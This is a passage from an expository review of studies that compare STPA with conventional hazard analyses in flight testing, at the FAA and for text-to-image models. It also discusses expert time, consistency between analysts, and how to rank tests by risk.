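Most case studies so far have applied STPA alone, so they can't show whether a conventional analysis would have found the same problems. A fair comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same system and the same number of hours, and keep each from seeing the other's results. Someone would then check which hazards were real and which led to a better test. Some of the studies below do part of this, but none does all of it.

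### An autonomous wingman

The conventional method in flight testing is test hazard analysis. The team fills in a worksheet for each test hazard, with its causes, mitigations and risk level. Montes (2016), a US Air Force flight-test engineer, compared this method with STPA on an Air Force project for his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*.

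The project tested software that flew one aircraft in formation with another. The software had no learned component. Two pilots sat in the wingman aircraft, one to run the test and one to take over if necessary. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School had written the conventional safety plan. Montes wrote a second plan based on an STPA that he did alone.

| | Conventional plan | STPA plan |
|---|---|---|
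| Time | About 10 hours | About 60 hours |
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Causes | 3 causes | 392 unsafe control actions |
| Actions to take once a hazard occurs | 1 | 8 |
| Length | 23 pages | 32 pages |

The STPA plan had 46 procedures for making the hazards less likely, and 28 of them were not in the students' plan. One required the pilot to read the number aloud when entering the vertical gap between the aircraft, because the panel needed one more digit than similar panels and a pilot who wanted 600 feet could easily enter 60. Montes also noticed that the lead pilot's display did not confirm that the wingman had received a command, so he required the two crews to confirm it by radio. The missing confirmation would also affect the finished product, because its lead pilot would send commands in the same way.

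The STPA missed one of the students' precautions, a minimum height of 5,000 feet above the ground. Montes had set altitude limits measured from sea level, but some of the routes passed near mountains.

The totals in the table exaggerate the difference. Montes chose his four hazards before he began, so the analysis did not discover them. An unsafe control action is also narrower than a cause on a worksheet, and he acknowledges that he could have merged some of the 392. He left the unsafe control actions out of the thesis because they were sensitive, so readers can't judge how many mattered. Some of the procedures on his list only stated as explicit rules what the students' plan already mentioned in passing elsewhere.

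Montes did not read the students' mitigations until he had finished his analysis, which makes the comparison fairer than most. He had read their technical plan and project description, and had asked them questions. The students knew the system better, but he spent six times as long on the analysis, and they might have found many of the same problems with another 50 hours. He was also developing his own extension of STPA, supervised by Nancy Leveson, who created the original method.

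Nobody established whether the extra procedures made the flights safer. The STPA plan was notional and never went before a safety review board, and Montes reports no change to the actual test. He, however, confirmed the panel and display problems by studying the design and talking to testers, so those two findings don't depend on the totals.

Montes then asked test professionals which plan they preferred. Twelve attended a briefing and eight completed the survey, including three of the students who had written the conventional plan. Seven of the eight found the STPA plan more informative, seven thought it easier to put into practice, and six found it easier to understand.

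The first two results passed his test of statistical significance, but that test is only approximate with so few people. If the respondents had no preference, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would still occur 7% of the time, by an exact calculation. The respondents knew that Montes had written the STPA plan, and he had just spent about an hour teaching them the method. The survey is therefore weak evidence, and it measured testers' preferences rather than their safety.

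Their comments are more useful to a planner. Some said the conventional method makes it easy to copy old worksheets without understanding the new system. Others pointed out that a worksheet describes a specific danger that a crew can remember during a flight, whereas a long list of procedures is harder to brief. A team could do the STPA first, then write a one-page briefing on the few scenarios the crew must recognise.

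### A model airliner

At the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, McCafferty and Bumgardner compared STPA with test hazard analysis on their remotely piloted model airliner, a 1:8.5 scale Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. The test team did the analysis with help from the design engineers. They examined 33 control actions and identified 73 ways in which these could be unsafe.

In one scenario, somebody bumps the throttle while the automatic guidance system is flying the aircraft. The operator then switches back to manual control, and the displays do not show that the throttle has moved. The team's remedies included noting the throttle position before the guidance system takes over and keeping clear of the throttle afterwards.

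McCafferty and Bumgardner judged that STPA was likely to identify more risks than a test hazard analysis and lead to more thorough mitigations, but would take "significantly more" time. They knew the aircraft's history from an earlier test campaign, but they did not compare their results with those of a test hazard analysis, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measured difference.

The study does show how an STPA can affect a test plan. When a mitigation amounted to checking that a function worked, the team moved it to a list of potential test points. McCafferty and Bumgardner do not report how many of these points the team flew or what it found.

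The analysis also corrected mistakes about the aircraft. The team members all insisted that the flaps did not move when the pilot commanded a roll, but according to the documentation, they did. The engineer who had programmed the controller then confirmed that the command to move them was in the code but switched off. The team was right about the aircraft's behaviour, but would have been wrong if someone had switched the command back on.

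STPA was less useful for deciding whether the engineers had chosen suitable batteries. It identified limited performance as a hazard, which prompted a discussion of battery margins, but the team still needed ordinary engineering calculations to settle the question.

### The Federal Aviation Administration's evaluation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored and published a larger evaluation, which compared the analysts' findings with later events. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 FAA specialists learned the method and tried it, together with experts from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies.

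The participants applied STPA to real systems that other teams had already put through the standard safety assessments. The organisers then compared both sets of findings with problems that had appeared in operation and that neither group had known about. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked.

This is the strongest design among the aviation studies, because it checks the predictions against what actually happened. But in the body of the report, Thomas and Van Houdt do not name the systems, count the known problems, or say how many of them each method found. They also don't report the number of false alarms, which matters because a team that lists hundreds of possible problems will probably include some that later occur.

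The choice of systems could also have decided the result. Suppose STPA and the standard method each find 80% of flaws, independently of each other. If the organisers choose only flaws that the standard method missed, the standard method scores 0% and STPA scores 80%, even though they are equally good. Thomas and Van Houdt do not explain how they chose the systems, so it is unclear whether this happened. In a better trial, the organisers would choose the systems before anyone looked at their operating records, then count every later problem, including those that only the standard method had predicted.

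Most of the published evidence is a survey of the participants. On each question, more than two-thirds of respondents gave the same answer, and all who answered said STPA was better at identifying assumptions about people and automation. Most also believed it would have caught the flaws in the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they already knew about the two crashes, so that answer is especially vulnerable to hindsight bias.

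Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. The participants gave their own views, not their agencies' official positions. They saw an opportunity to use STPA to identify missing test cases, but the evaluation did not include a full certification project. The body of the report also gives no example of a test that changed because of the analysis.

### Machine learning and text-to-image models

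There is even less comparative evidence on learned components, and the first study collected only opinions. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They introduced the interviewees to STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, analysts list the ways each part or step could fail, and score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

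The interviewees thought both methods could add structure to their work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. These were first reactions, and only two of the 30 interviewees were engineers. Nobody used either method to analyse a system, so the interviews can't show which method finds more problems.

Rismani, again the lead author, then tried both methods with Shelby and colleagues in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They analysed how professional artists might use a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such models. They divided the work into three parts: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and using the product.

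| Part of the analysis | Failures found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |

The two methods each took 10 to 12 hours per part and produced almost the same number of items, unlike in Montes's comparison. His STPA produced more than six unsafe control actions an hour, compared with about two here. The difference probably reflects how finely the analysts divided their lists, and is another reason not to judge a method by its totals.

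Both the STPA and the FMEA found that a filter meant to remove other languages might also remove new English words, including words used mainly by particular social groups. Only the STPA found problems in how the teams dealt with each other. In one unsafe control action, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements tells the product team what to filter, but too late for anyone to build the filter. The analysts might have found this with FMEA if they had listed communication between teams as a step, but they listed only the filtering steps.

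A tester could check for both problems. For the first, the tester could pass 500 captions with new words and 500 similar captions with older words through the filter, and compare how many of each it rejects. For the second, the tester could audit past projects and compare the date of each requirement with the date the team fixed the training data. A test of the finished model's image quality would not identify either cause.

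Rismani and her co-workers did not run such tests or check whether the problems existed at a real company. The lead author led both analyses, with comments from three co-authors, so she could carry ideas from one to the other. This may have made the results more alike than if separate teams had done the analyses. None of the researchers had ten years of experience in safety engineering, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. The study is reasonable evidence that STPA directs attention to relations between teams, but not that it finds more hazards overall.

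### The cost in expert time

Several of these studies support the objection that STPA takes too much expert time. Montes estimated that even a knowledgeable team with better tools would need 40 hours for his project, four times as long as the students took. McCafferty and Bumgardner needed 10 to 15 hours just to learn the method. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a facilitator who has led large STPA projects for years, and few test teams have one.

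How serious this is depends on what STPA replaces. A test hazard analysis is a short exercise, so almost any formal method would take longer. Some regulators in the FAA's evaluation thought STPA could save money because they were comparing it with the much more demanding assessments that aircraft makers must complete, but they did not measure a saving. For the text-to-image model, the two methods took about the same time.

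A team can reduce the work by limiting what it analyses. McCafferty and Bumgardner left out most of the aircraft's internal commands, partly because the design was fixed and an earlier study had covered component failures. Montes suggests that a test centre analyse its control room, air traffic control and test range once, then reuse the results in every project. Each team would still have to check whether the earlier assumptions held for its own aircraft.

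Language models could also draft parts of the analysis, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* proposed in 2025, but the need to check the drafts would limit the time saved. Montes spent 40 hours on his 392 unsafe control actions and thought that better software for the tables would reduce this to 30 at best, so most of the time went on thinking. If a language model drafted all 392 and an expert spent four minutes checking each, the checking alone would take about 26 hours.

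Both software and an engineer need to check a draft analysis, as in the 2026 study *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. Software can confirm that each entry names a real command and a listed hazard, but not that the draft includes every important context.

To look for omissions, an expert could analyse two or three commands before seeing the draft, which would otherwise influence what they think of. If the expert finds 20 unsafe control actions and the draft contains only 14 of them, the team has good reason to distrust the rest of the draft.

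The Dutch team considered its shared understanding of the aircraft a critical by-product of building the control structure together. A language model could produce a neat diagram from the documents, but the team would then not have had the argument about the flaps. It therefore seems better to use a language model for tables and consistency checks, and to let the testers and designers draw the control structure themselves.

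### Different analysts, different results

Another objection is that the results depend too much on the analyst. Montes missed the mountains because he knew less about the routes than the students did. McCafferty and Bumgardner deleted an unsafe control action because it required a faulty start-up, poor communication and an operator with their hands off the controls, all at the same time. Another team might have kept it, especially after an accident like the one in Tempe, where several weaknesses combined.

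Conventional methods have the same problem. Survey respondents told Montes that the existing process relied on experienced reviewers to catch what the planners had missed. When he examined several hundred old worksheets at Edwards Air Force Base, he judged that only 40% of the "hazards" met STPA's definition. The others were accidents, or specific actions and causes. This shows that testers had used "hazard" for several different things, but it doesn't prove that the worksheets were unsafe, because the definition he applied was STPA's own.

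Structured tools can make analyses more consistent. Montes suggests that each test centre keep a standard list of hazards, and tools such as PASTA can check the links between entries. Neither will lead an analyst to consider an omitted factor such as the mountains, so a team also needs people who know the routes and reviewers who did not take part in the analysis.

Two independent teams could also estimate how much they had both missed. Suppose the first team finds 40 loss scenarios and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all the scenarios that exist, the total is 60:

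40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 scenarios, so about 10 remain. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate is still useful as a warning. If the teams had only five scenarios in common, the estimated total would rise to 240, and neither list could be treated as nearly complete.

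Two full analyses would double the cost. A programme could have the second team analyse only the few commands that could cause a death, and extend the work if the lists differ a lot.

### Ranking tests without probabilities

STPA also gives no probabilities, so a team with ten days of testing can't use it to decide which of 70 scenarios to try first. McCafferty and Bumgardner defend the omission because, without probabilities, their team could not dismiss an action by saying that the operator would never do it, and had to ask when the operator might. One participant in the FAA's evaluation said that assigning a number to human performance is misleading because it ignores the context.

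Those are good reasons to leave out probabilities while looking for scenarios, but the team still has to choose among the scenarios afterwards. Montes's format lacks the overall risk rating that the conventional plan gives reviewers, and he left the problem for future work.

The simplest solution is to add ratings once the list is complete, as MITRE did for its question-answering tool. A team could borrow FMEA's scores, which run from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. But very different problems can get the same number. A possible collision with scores of 10, 2 and 6 gets 120, and so does a minor loss of data with scores of 3, 8 and 5. A team should therefore rank the scenarios by severity first, and use the other scores to order those of similar severity.

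Another option is a risk-based test strategy, such as Virginia Tech's 2025 TRAITES framework. Risk-based testing generally puts the most effort where a test is likely to prevent the most harm. One way to estimate this is to multiply the chance that a problem exists by the harm it would do and the chance that the test would reveal it, then divide by the number of days the test takes. The figures below are invented for a project like the autonomous wingman and assume that the team can fix any problem it finds.

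| Problem | Chance it exists | Harm if it remains | Chance the test reveals it | Days | Harm prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots enter the wrong vertical gap | 30% | 100 | 80% | 0.5 | 48 |
| The wingman turns into the lead aircraft after losing its data link | 10% | 100 | 90% | 2 | 4.5 |
| The recorder loses test data | 50% | 5 | 90% | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The simulator test of the panel should clearly come first. The other two tests are tied, but only because of a guess about how likely a data link problem is. If that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the value of testing for the problem ranges from 0.45 to 13.5 per day, which could put that test either second or last. The team could spend a few hours in a simulator narrowing the range before it commits two days of flying.

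Such uncertainty is likely to be greater for a learned component, because a new model has no operating record and retraining can make old estimates wrong. The team should therefore record each rating with the range behind it. A scenario that could cause a death should stay near the top of the list until the team has evidence that it is unlikely, even if the first estimate of its likelihood is low.
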